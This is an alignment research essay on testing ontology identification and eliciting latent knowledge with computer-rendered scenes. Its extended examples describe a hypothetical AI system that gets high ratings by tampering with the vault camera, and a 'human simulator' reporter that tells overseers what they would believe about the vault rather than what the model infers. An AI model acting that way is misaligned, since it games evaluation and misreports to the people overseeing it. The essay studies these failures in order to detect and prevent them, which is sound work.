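# Testing ontology identification on vision models with a known renderer

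## Ontology identification and what a known renderer adds

Ontology identification is the problem of finding how the variables inside a trained machine-learning model correspond to the concepts that people use. An ontology here is the set of variables a person or model uses to describe the world. A person describes a room by its furniture and who is standing in it, while a neural network that has learned to predict video of the room describes it with hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. Knowing which combinations of those numbers stand for "the door is open" would let a person read off what the network has inferred about the door.

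The problem matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because a capable model may infer something important that its ordinary output leaves out. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied it early on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extended it to models trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its error. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

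If a network's numbers seem to mean that a door is open while the camera shows it shut, an experimenter can't tell whether the proposed translation has failed without knowing the door's real state. Computer-generated images avoid this problem. A renderer is a program that turns a full description of a scene into an image, so the description is a record of what the scene contained. An experimenter can train or test a vision model on such images and check every claim about the model's knowledge against that record. The original alignment problem involves a diamond and a burglar, and whether rendered vision is a fair small-scale version of it depends on how closely the two match.

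### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so they build an AI system to operate them. The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

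The weakness is that people judge the video, although they care about what happens in the room. A sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a good fake, or makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens, scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. Extra cameras help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they help against sophisticated plans. They also think the owners are in a bad position if they must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

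The predictor, though, must have represented the tampering somehow, because forecasting that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left requires tracking what the thief did to the camera. This information, which is in the predictor's internal state but not in its output, is the "latent knowledge" of the report's title. To extract it, the owners add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and can reject any plan for which the answer is no without understanding how the tampering works.

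The owners can only supply training answers for the reporter in situations they understand, so they let a weak AI operate the vault. If it tampers with the camera, anyone can spot the tampering. The owners label these easy cases, train the reporter until it agrees with the labels, and hope that it stays accurate when a stronger system makes plans they cannot follow.

### Two reporters with identical scores

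Christiano and colleagues test this hope theoretically. They suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, which is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which, together with probabilities for those dependencies. When some variables are fixed to what the camera has seen, the net gives a probability for every value of the others. They suppose that the person also reasons with a Bayes net, but one with different variables.

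One reporter that training might produce is the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into the person's variables. The person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A short routine could then translate between them by searching the points for the diamond and looking up which of the person's values covers that location.

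Training might equally produce the human simulator. This reporter takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, from the predictor, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters give different answers only when the footage is misleading.

| What happens in the vault | Can a person tell from the footage? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
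|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after doctoring the camera | No | No | Yes |

Training can include the top two rows, but not the bottom one with a correct label, because the labellers would get it wrong. On everything they can label correctly, both reporters have the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find. When the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator copies them and so scores better than the reporter that tells the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), on training language models to generalise to stronger oversight, still uses the distinction between these two reporters to frame the problem.

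The vault example leaves many details unspecified, so Christiano and colleagues also give a precise example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor has learned the rules and keeps a probability for each possible history of the whole grid. People in this world see only total counts of live cells over large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, including one of size five that drifts diagonally, which they call a D. Suppose someone asks whether a D is at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes a D and adds up the probabilities of all histories with that pattern there at that time. The human simulator reduces each history to the counts a person would see, infers objects from them as a person would, and reports the result. Christiano and colleagues write out both as short programs.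 The right answer is unambiguous because the rules of the world and the pattern of cells that makes each object are written down.

### The narrow problem and the missing middle

Eliciting latent knowledge is the general task of getting a model to report what it has inferred, however it works inside. Christiano and colleagues reserve "ontology identification" for the special case in which the model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. This excludes models that learn or plan while they run. They were unsure whether the special case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

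They also limit the questions to those that a person already understands and that have a clear answer, such as whether the diamond has left the room. The reporter doesn't have to decide whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it one tiny piece at a time. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an "ontology translation", a linear map from a model's features to a human's, which is mathematically related to the direct translator.

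Defining a correct translation is harder. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify the functions from the predictor's variables to the person's, or even a reason to expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the person's net both predict well because they correspond to reality, so a correct translation goes from the predictor to reality and from reality to the person. *Prizes for ELK proposals* similarly describes a map between two nets that reflect one underlying reality. In the vault example, people need the reporter because they have no direct access to that reality.

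The same gap shows up in training. Christiano and colleagues remark that they would be in better shape with ground-truth labels, which record what happened rather than what a person thought had happened. Such labels could cover the bottom row of the table, where the human simulator would fail. They do not think better labels of the kinds they considered would suffice in the worst case, because other bad reporters could also pass. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that correct evaluation throughout training does not by itself guarantee an honest agent, even when the agent and developers already share the same variables.

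### A scene with a record

A renderer supplies the middle term, for a small and artificial reality. Write z for the description that the renderer receives, g for the renderer and x for the image. Then

x = g(z).

The entries of z are the scene variables. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) uses the same notation, with g as the rendering function. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) spells out the assumption, usually made with this setup, that the image depends on how the scene is arranged at that moment and not on how it is moving.

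Take a scene with a small red ball and a larger blue cube on a floor. A camera stands near floor level with a lamp behind it, and neither ever moves. For one frame of a video, z might hold these values:

| Scene variable | Ball | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the scene | yes | yes |
| Sideways position (metres right of the camera's line of sight) | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Distance from the camera (metres) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
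| Width (metres) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Hue | red | blue |
| Rotation | no visible effect | 20° |

The lamp's brightness brings the total to twelve entries. The renderer turns them into an image of, say, 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, which is 49,152 numbers. A predictor trained to forecast the next frame of such videos receives only the images, not z. It turns the recent frames into internal features, perhaps 768 numbers, and computes its forecast from them. None of these features is labelled "ball" or "distance".

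Now a person asks, "Is there a ball behind the cube?" The record determines the answer, which is yes if z contains a ball, its distance is greater than the cube's, and the straight line from the camera to the ball runs through the cube. In the frame above, the answer is no. If the ball rolls right until its sideways position is 0.45, the cube covers it completely, its shadow is also hidden, and the answer becomes yes. A reporter has to reach the same answer from the 768 features.

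Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the simulation's code and the renderer that turns it into video of us walking around. The code stands for the predictor's net. It predicts everything correctly, but people still have to work out which parts of it correspond to a person or a diamond. A rendered test reverses the roles, because people wrote the code and know what its variables mean, while the model has only the video. The model's own variables are still unfamiliar, but people can compare them with the code's variables.

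Vision researchers already build data sources of this kind for their own purposes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, wanted a short list of continuous scene variables, a renderer that always draws the same image from the same description, and several objects in each scene.

### The case in six premises

The argument for rendered vision as a testbed is meant to show that if a method finds the correspondence between a vision model's features and a renderer's scene variables, this is real evidence that it would find the correspondence between a powerful model's variables and the human concepts that matter. The argument needs six premises.

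1. *The scene variables are, or determine, what people ask about.* "What colour is the cube?" names an entry of z. "Is there a ball behind the cube?" names none, but a rule that someone can write down computes the answer from several entries. This premise gives the test its answer key. Without it, the experimenter would have a perfect record of the wrong things, and a model could match that record while its users' questions went unanswered.

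2. *The images determine the scene variables well enough for a model to know them.* Eliciting knowledge presupposes knowledge. The vault story works because the predictor could not have made its forecast without registering the theft. In the same way, a wrong answer about the ball's distance counts against a reporter only if the frames gave the predictor enough to infer the distance. The premise makes failures informative, by ruling out the excuse that there was nothing to report.

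3. *A readout that matches the renderer's record shows that the model represents the scene variables.* The usual readout is a probe, a small model trained to predict a scene variable from the larger model's internal state. Suppose that a probe learns from some scenes to give the ball's distance and then gets it right on new ones. With this premise, the experimenter may conclude that the predictor itself has inferred the distance, and that the probe has found where. A score on a test becomes a statement about the model's ontology.

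4. *The model's outputs depend on the scene variables as the renderer's images do.* A network might carry a number that tracks the ball and make no use of it. When Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a model knows something, they include a feature of its computation that tracks the fact and that lowers its loss because it does so. A renderer allows a direct check. Change the predictor's internal state so as to move the ball half a metre to the left, let the predictor finish its forecast, then make the same change to z and render the result. If the two pictures agree, the correspondence holds for what the model does as well as for what a probe can read. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, chose environments with known simulators, one of them a world of two moving discs, so that they could check the right response to every edit.

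5. *The set-up can reproduce an overseer who is wrong where the model is right.* The overseer is the person, or the simulated stand-in, who labels answers during training. An experiment in which the overseer is always right cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so it would leave out the very thing that makes the vault hard. In the example, the experimenter can give the predictor the whole video and the overseer only the last frame, after the ball has gone behind the cube. The overseer sees a cube and says that there is no ball. The predictor has the earlier frames, and may well have kept track of it. Training uses the overseer's labels, and the record stays out of sight until the marking, when it shows which of the two reporters training has produced.

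6. *A method that passes here will work where there is no renderer.* Everything up to this point concerns balls, cubes and other things that someone chose to put in a file. The models that worry Christiano and colleagues learn from a world for which nobody has a z, and their users could not mark the answers if they wanted to. This premise carries the result across. It turns success on rendered scenes from a fact about computer graphics into evidence about alignment.

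The conclusion needs all six premises, but smaller claims need fewer. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to determine which of two probes reads positions more accurately from a network, because the probes can be ranked using the record alone. The claim that the network has an internal picture of the scene and uses it to make forecasts needs the first four. Premise 5 introduces dishonest reporters, the subject of the ARC report. No published experiment appears to test all six premises on one model, so the evidence bears on only one or two premises at a time.

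## Scene variables, model variables and human concepts

A test on rendered images involves three vocabularies. The renderer uses z, the list of scene variables. The model computes with features whose meaning nobody wrote down. People ask questions in words such as "behind", "blue" and "chair". The record covers only the scene variables, so we can use it to grade an answer only if premise 1 is true, meaning that whatever people ask about is an entry of z or follows from the entries.

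A model's concepts can overlap with human ones and still go beyond them. In *Asking without Telling* (2020), for example, a yes-or-no classifier sorts inputs into unnamed subclasses before answering, so that a researcher can look at what each subclass contains. In BERT and ELMo, two networks that turn text into numbers, some subclasses matched categories that people already use, such as names of people. Others separated large numbers from small ones, a distinction missing from the standard labels.

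### Writing the answer key

Some entries of z are too specific to use as they stand. The cube's rotation was 20°, but a plain blue cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so 110°, 200° and 290° all give the same image. A model that outputs 110° is consistent with the image, but comparing its output directly with the record gives an error of 90°. The experimenter can instead score cos 4θ and sin 4θ, where θ is the rotation, because they have the same values at all four angles. This is better than scoring the remainder after dividing θ by 90°, which creates a false jump between 89° and 0°. If each side of the cube has its own colour, the four rotations look different and the original entry is the right target.

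Position has a different problem, because there are many equally good ways to write it. In the record, the cube is 0.3 metres to the right and 2.0 metres ahead. In polar coordinates, the same place is 2.02 metres away at an angle of 8.5°. A renderer could draw the same picture from either pair, but the choice affects the scores. An error of one degree is about 3.5 centimetres at two metres and 35 centimetres at twenty, so a model with a small error in degrees may still have a large error in metres for distant objects.

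Questions about how objects relate to each other need a rule. Suppose someone asks whether the cube blocks the camera's view of the ball's centre. Look at the scene from above, with the camera at the origin, x measured to the right and d measured forwards. The ball is at (x_b, d_b) and the cube is at (x_c, d_c), with width w and rotation θ. Every point on the straight line from the camera to the ball has coordinates (t·x_b, t·d_b) for some t between 0 and 1. Measured along the cube's own two sides, the distances of that point from the cube's centre are

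p(t) = (t·x_b − x_c) cos θ + (t·d_b − d_c) sin θ

q(t) = −(t·x_b − x_c) sin θ + (t·d_b − d_c) cos θ

and the function is

blocked(z) = yes if both objects are present and some t between 0 and 1 gives |p(t)| ≤ w/2 and |q(t)| ≤ w/2; otherwise no.

Height doesn't matter here because the cube is taller than the ball and the camera is near the floor. In the recorded frame, p(t) runs from −0.97 to −0.79 and w/2 is 0.4, so the line misses the cube. Once the ball has rolled to x_b = 0.45, the line goes through the centre of the cube at t = 2/3, and the answer is yes.

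A person who says a ball behind a cube is "hidden" may mean that the whole ball is out of sight. The experimenter can measure how much of the ball is hidden by rendering the scene with and without the cube and calculating what share of the ball's pixels disappears. People would still have to agree on whether a ball with 90% of its pixels missing counts as hidden.

A function for "chair" is much harder to write. A renderer represents a chair as a few thousand triangles, each with a material. The file may include the word "chair", but deleting it would not change the image. A rule that asks for a level surface at knee height with a back behind it would include some shelves and exclude beanbags. The practical alternative is to have people label the rendered objects, but then the answer key contains their mistakes and disagreements. So premise 1 is safe for colour, place and visibility, but doubtful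 for categories like furniture. This is a limited problem, because Christiano and colleagues only want answers to clear-cut questions.

A human word can also be too coarse. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. People who can't yet tell them apart might own a lump of jadeite that some process turns into nephrite. If they ask whether the jade is still there, a reporter can truthfully answer yes, even though the model has registered a change that the owners might have cared about a lot. An experimenter could reproduce this with two materials that have different entries in z but share an everyday name. The reporter could check whether its answer would change under finer versions of the word, and attach a warning if so.

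### Renderers with foreign variables

The biggest problem with the approach is that people chose the scene variables. Positions and hues are in z because graphics programmers think about objects that have positions and hues. The true ontology is therefore human by construction, whereas ARC is worried about models with a foreign one. A method might pass every test on such scenes only because the scenes were built from human concepts.

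The model receives only pixels, so its features could be organised in almost any way, which reduces the worry a little. The worry remains because a world of separate solid objects probably leads a model to track separate solid objects.

A better reply is to use a renderer whose variables don't represent objects, and then ask the reporter to identify objects. For example, a voxel renderer takes a grid of small cells of space, each with a colour and an opacity. A room four metres on each side, cut into two-centimetre cells, has eight million of them. The ball is about 1,770 red cells, none of which is labelled as part of a ball. The experimenter fills the grid from an ordinary object file and keeps that file as the answer key. The reporter receives only the grid and has to locate the ball.

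If the voxel program and the object program draw identical pictures, a model trained on those pictures will be the same whichever program drew them. Foreign variables therefore matter only if the foreign world looks different, or if the reporter takes the renderer's own state as input, so that the renderer stands in for the predictor. Using the renderer's state gives a clean test of translation, but it leaves out the ontologies that training produces.

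A light field is further from human concepts than a voxel grid. It gives the colour of the light that passes through each point of a region in each direction, and a renderer makes a picture by selecting the rays that enter the camera. No entry corresponds to a part of the ball, so to find the ball, a reporter would have to detect that many red rays, traced backwards, start from the same surface.

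The weights of an image-generating network are even stranger. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output its colour. Running such a network over every pixel produces one picture. They took a network that draws a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from fifteen at a time, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

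The bred and trained networks represent the skull differently inside. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw it as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patches. Changing single weights in the bred network sometimes opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing them in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that mean nothing to a person.

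Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they tried other coordinates for its features, and when they changed its weights in random directions, which doesn't require choosing coordinates. This counts against the objection that a rotation of the features would reveal a tidy representation of the skull. However, they examined only three pictures in depth, the networks are tiny, and their extension of the result to large language models is an analogy. The experiment does establish that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and have very different ontologies, so an experimenter can't determine which ontology a model has by testing outputs alone.

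Treating such weights as scene variables doesn't reproduce the vault problem, however, because that problem needs a fact that the image can hide. The width of the skull's mouth is a fact about the picture itself, and there is no actual skull for the picture to misrepresent. One untested fix would be to train a network to imitate an object renderer from several cameras at once and keep the object file. The network's weights would then be foreign to us, but the file would still record what was behind the cube.

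### Which mismatches a renderer can produce

Christiano and colleagues describe three ways an AI's ontology could differ from a human one. The AI might work at a lower level, for example with atoms where people think of rigid bodies. They find this a useful picture but do not consider it very likely. The AI might work at a higher level, making long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology that don't involve individual people. Or the mismatch might be messy, neither clearly higher nor clearly lower. This last case worries them by far the most, and they give the example of large language models, whose internals include some structures that people recognise and many that they don't.

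Voxels produce the lower-level mismatch, but in an easy form. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, hoping that direct translation would be simpler than simulating a person. Their counterexample is that direct translation may need increasingly complicated functions as more layers separate the ontologies (molecules, then atoms, then fields), while the human simulator stays the same size. Finer voxels do not recreate this problem. Halving the width of the cells raises their number to 64 million, which makes the search slower, but the same short program still finds the ball by grouping red cells that touch.

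The higher-level mismatch is difficult to produce with any renderer. A program could take the instruction "untidiness 0.7" and scatter toys over a floor, but it must compute each toy's position before drawing it, so its state contains the facts that people ask about. By contrast, the AI that Christiano and colleagues imagine might never represent individual things. The experimenter could show the reporter only the untidiness score, but then the reporter would have no way to find the position of a particular toy.

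Trained network weights come closest to the messy mismatch between a model's variables and human concepts. They are also the case where the experimenter knows least about what a successful translation would look like, apart from the answers it should give.

### Carrying a concept from one model to another

Translating a concept between two ontologies can be simple when both are known. For example, a row of ten cells might contain a red circle that always moves right and a pair of blue circles that move together and bounce off the ends. One Bayes net tracks the red circle's position, the blue pair's position and the blue pair's direction, so a state might be (2, 4, 1). Another net gives each cell one of six local states and represents the same moment as (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0).

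In the object-centred net, the third variable is the direction of the blue pair. The cell-by-cell net has no single variable for direction, but a short rule recovers it: the pair is moving right if any cell contains a 4 or 5, and left if any contains a 2 or 3. A decision tree or small neural network could learn that rule from examples labelled by the object-centred net.

There is a general version of this. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the functions that turn a sequence of observations into the states of two models, and let c₁ read some concept from the first model's state. If ℓ₂ is reversible, so that its output determines the observations, the same concept in the second model is

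c₂(s) = c₁(ℓ₁(ℓ₂⁻¹(s))).

The formula recovers the observations from the second model's state s, gives them to the first model, and reads off the answer. With complete data, this translation always exists. If the first model is a person, however, the reporter works out what the camera saw and answers as a person who saw it would, which makes it the human simulator. In the row of cells, this translation agrees with the direct translator only because both nets infer the true state. A translation that works on every observed case can therefore still give wrong answers in the vault, where the person's inference fails.

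Even the simple part is harder with learned models. A variational autoencoder combines an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, with a decoder network, which redraws the image from that list. An informal test compared two of these autoencoders, of different sizes, trained on a set of small clothing pictures called FashionMNIST. Each could use up to twenty numbers, but the smaller one usually used five and the larger one ten.

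The aim was to find "shoe height" in both autoencoders by encoding a whitened-out shoe and a copy two pixels taller, taking the difference between their encodings, and moving other shoes along it. In the smaller autoencoder, this made shoes taller, though only roughly and over short distances. Large moves produced unrecognisable images. In the larger autoencoder, shoes became both taller and brighter. Making the height and brightness directions perpendicular did not separate the two, partly because the brightness direction depended on how the shoe was brightened.

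This was a short project with a handful of shoes, and whether a shoe had become taller was judged only by eye. FashionMNIST doesn't record the height or lighting of its shoes, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger model had conflated two independent properties or had correctly learned that tall shoes in this collection tend to be bright. A renderer could settle that by drawing one shoe at every combination of height and brightness.

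### When a translation must exist

Some concepts may survive translation into any reasonable ontology. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for the conditions that guarantee this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which it infers rather than observes. Alice wants to know whether her latent Λ will be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

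They use two conditions. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it is redundant across the parts of a system, so that any part reveals it, and if the parts give no further information about each other once it is known. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch shows the colour. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about a distant one.

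Their main theorem assumes that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so anything the two parts share must pass through it. If Alice's latent is redundant, meaning that it can be read from either part, then the parts share it and Bob's latent must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary if every mediating latent is to determine Alice's. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent is a function of that choice only if X₁ determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

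The result also holds approximately. For example, someone might toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, note whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeat this with another 1,000 tosses. The two majorities nearly always agree. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

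In the scene with the ball and cube, let X₁ and X₂ be two video frames far enough apart that the ball's position in one doesn't help predict its position in the other. Both frames show the cube's hue, so the hue is redundant, and any predictor whose features account for everything the frames share must contain it in some form. The same is true of the cube's rotation, up to a quarter turn. The ball's position at a particular moment isn't redundant, because the other frame doesn't reveal it. When the ball is behind the cube, even the frame from that moment doesn't show where it is.

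This is a serious limit for alignment because the guarantee covers only facts that show up in two separate observations, while the vault problem is about a theft that the thief has removed from the footage. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that natural latents do not always exist, and that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's can also be extremely complicated. If Bob's latent is a raw frame, the function must do all the visual processing needed to recover the cube's hue.

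### Correct translations and consistent ones

A reporter resembles a dictionary that connects each human word to something in the predictor's state. Training favours any dictionary under which the labelled answers are true, and logic suggests that this is a weak constraint. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation in which they are all true, and logicians can build one from ordinary numbers. A large predictor's state contains many things that a word could be connected to. If the labelled scenes always had eggs wherever they had diamonds, the dictionary could connect "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs.

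Such a reporter accurately reports what its dictionary gives it, but the dictionary is wrong. In an extreme version, the reporter predicts what the labeller would say about each new scene, then chooses a dictionary that makes that answer true. It is still formally translating, but it is no more useful than a human simulator.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar argument. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) traces it to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that, by loose enough standards, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped to block this conclusion by requiring the mapping between the physical system and the computation to respect cause and effect.

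Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't enough for neural networks. They study maps between a network's internal state and the variables of an algorithm. A map is good if replacing an internal value changes the network's output the same way that replacing the matching variable changes the algorithm's output. If maps can be arbitrarily complicated, a good map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, given a few conditions, such as that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.

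Another test used language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. They had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Flexible maps matched a simple algorithm to these models almost perfectly, even on examples held back from the fitting. Linear maps came close only after the model had finished training. So if the map is powerful enough to do the computation itself, a good score on new examples of the same kind doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm.

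No single reply settles the matter. More labels and a preference for simple dictionaries will break accidental matches like the one between eggs and diamonds. A renderer is well suited to this because the experimenter can place every object independently. But a reporter that tracks the labeller's opinion is also simple and fits new labels. Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the worst cases but misses anything a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow.

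Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that the space of sensible dictionaries may be small. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have divided the world into likely candidates before they hear the word. This shows that human ontologies resemble each other. Whether a trained network has the same candidates needs to be tested, and the two skull networks are a reason not to assume it does.

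*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a contrived map may count as a minimal kind of implementation, but denies that it explains much. A good map should predict what the system will do in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, a child might be able to say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child does this by comparing "same" with "same", the skill should carry over to pairs of arrows. A map that depends on features foreign to how the system works is unlikely to predict that. Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances is a more demanding test than held-out examples, and a renderer can create those circumstances by changing the kinds of object, the camera or the lighting.

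Another proposal is to train the reporter on what researchers find when they study the predictor's internals. The researchers could track each feature from when it first appears in training, so a feature that forms just as the predictor starts to see cats would be a good candidate for a cat detector. This training would favor a reporter that follows the predictor's structure. But the reporter would also copy the researchers' mistakes, and the methods for interpreting networks would need to improve a lot first.

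True labels from a renderer help against a mistaken labeller, but they can penalise a correct translation. A translation is supposed to convey what the predictor has inferred, and the predictor can be wrong. Suppose the ball is 3.0 metres away and the predictor has inferred 3.2. The correct translation is "3.2 metres", which counts as an error against the renderer's labels. A reporter that ignores the predictor's inference and measures the distance from the frames could answer "3.0 metres" and get a better score. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes the possibility of error in its criteria for representation: an internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

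The predictor's mistakes are therefore useful evidence. An experimenter could collect scenes in which the predictor forecasts the wrong position for the ball, get the ball's position at that future moment from the reporter, and render the reported scene. If the rendered image matches the mistaken forecast better than it matches the real next frame, the reporter is probably reading the predictor's inference. The test isn't conclusive, because the predictor may have inferred the right position and made the error later, when converting it to pixels.

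## Which scene variables an image determines

The record of a scene can contain facts that the image doesn't show. Suppose a renderer draws one plain sphere against an empty background, lit by a distant lamp. The sphere has either radius 1 at a distance of 10 units or radius 2 at a distance of 20 units. In both cases it covers an angle of 2·arcsin(radius ÷ distance) = 11.5° and has the same shading, so the two images are identical. Premise 2 therefore fails for size and distance in these scenes.

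Suppose the smaller, nearer sphere accounts for 70% of these images. A method that receives only the image can't distinguish the two cases, so its best strategy is to always answer "radius 1", which is right 70% of the time. Choosing "radius 1" at random 70% of the time and "radius 2" otherwise would be right only 58% of the time. A larger network or longer training cannot raise the accuracy above 70%. If the method must instead estimate distance and is scored by squared error, its best answer is the average, 13, although no sphere is at that distance. The root-mean-square error is then 4.6.

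Other things in the scene can resolve the ambiguity. Take a level camera 10 centimetres above a floor, with a 60° field of view and an image 128 pixels wide. A ball 0.3 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres touches the floor about two pixels lower in the image than a ball 0.6 metres wide at 6 metres. This cue works only because the camera's height is fixed. If the camera viewing the larger ball were 20 centimetres above the floor, the second scene would be the first at twice the scale, and the images would be identical. So whether premise 2 holds depends on the variable, the image resolution and what varies between scenes.

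### Shape, paint and light

Lighting creates another ambiguity. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, begin with marble reliefs that rise only 5 centimetres from their background but look fully three-dimensional from the front. They consider matte objects, distant lamps and parallel lines of sight, which approximate the view from a distant camera. If f(x, y) is the depth of the surface at each point of the image, another surface can produce exactly the same images:

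f̄(x, y) = λ·f(x, y) + μx + νy, with λ > 0.

The number λ flattens or stretches the surface, while μ and ν tilt it. The paint and the lamp must also change to keep the image the same. The brightness of a lit point is b · s. The vector s points towards the lamp, and its length is the lamp's strength. The vector b is perpendicular to the surface, and its length is the albedo, the share of light the paint reflects. Multiplying s by any invertible 3 × 3 matrix A, and b by the inverse transpose of A, leaves b · s unchanged. For most matrices, the new vectors b don't fit together into a surface, but the matrices that correspond to the formula above do give a surface and also leave every shadow in the same place.

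For example, take λ = 0.5 and no tilt. One patch of the original surface faces the camera and another is turned 45° towards the lamp.

| | Original | Half-depth copy |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the lamp and the line of sight | 45° | 63° |
| Lamp strength | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Albedo of the patch facing the camera | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Albedo of the turned patch | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Brightness of the patch facing the camera | 0.40 | 0.40 |
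| Brightness of the turned patch | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The surface's albedo often hardly matters in practice. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered a laser-scanned head at depths from half to one and a half times the original, without changing its albedo, and the differences were still not visible from the front. They note that shading can reveal flattening by a factor of ten.

With parallel lines of sight, a small unknown movement of the object or camera leaves λ undetermined, and recovering the true shape takes at least three images from different viewpoints. With perspective, two images can be enough, but the estimate is sensitive to noise when the movement is small. Shadows remain ambiguous even with perspective. Kriegman and Belhumeur show that for any finite set of point lamps, a family of shapes casts the same shadows if the lamps move to match the change in shape.

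An experimenter who varies shape, paint and lighting freely may therefore be trying to recover a depth that the images don't determine. If the paint and the strength of the lamp are known, only the true shape and its mirror image in depth remain possible, and shadows that one part of the object casts on another can distinguish them. This ambiguity is less likely in the scene with the ball and cube, because the lamp never moves and each object has a single colour.

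### The best achievable score

With a known renderer and a known distribution of scenes, an experimenter can work out how much the images reveal. Call the variable in question y. For a given image x, keep only the scenes that the renderer draws as x, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. This gives P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the image. The highest possible accuracy is

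A* = average over images of the largest P(y | x).

For numerical answers, a common score is R², the share of the variance in y that the predictions explain. Its highest possible value is

R²* = 1 − (average variance of y given x) ÷ (total variance of y).

Suppose 60% of the sphere images also show a floor that reveals the distance, while the other 40% are ambiguous with the same 70–30 odds. The best achievable accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. If a probe gets 85%, only 3 of the 15 points it misses can be due to the model or the probe, because the images lack the information needed to get the other 12. Always answering "radius 1" would score 70%, so the probe gains 15 of the 18 points available above that baseline.

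No probe on the model's features can beat the best score achievable from the images, because the model computes its features from those images and can't add information about the scene. But the calculation of that best score has to use everything the model received. Suppose the ball is 3 metres away and hidden by the cube in the last frame of a video. Ignoring shadows, its sideways position could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 1.22 metres. If every position in that range is equally likely, the best guess from the last frame has a typical error of 39 centimetres. The guess could be much better if it also used earlier frames that showed the ball rolling behind the cube at a steady speed.

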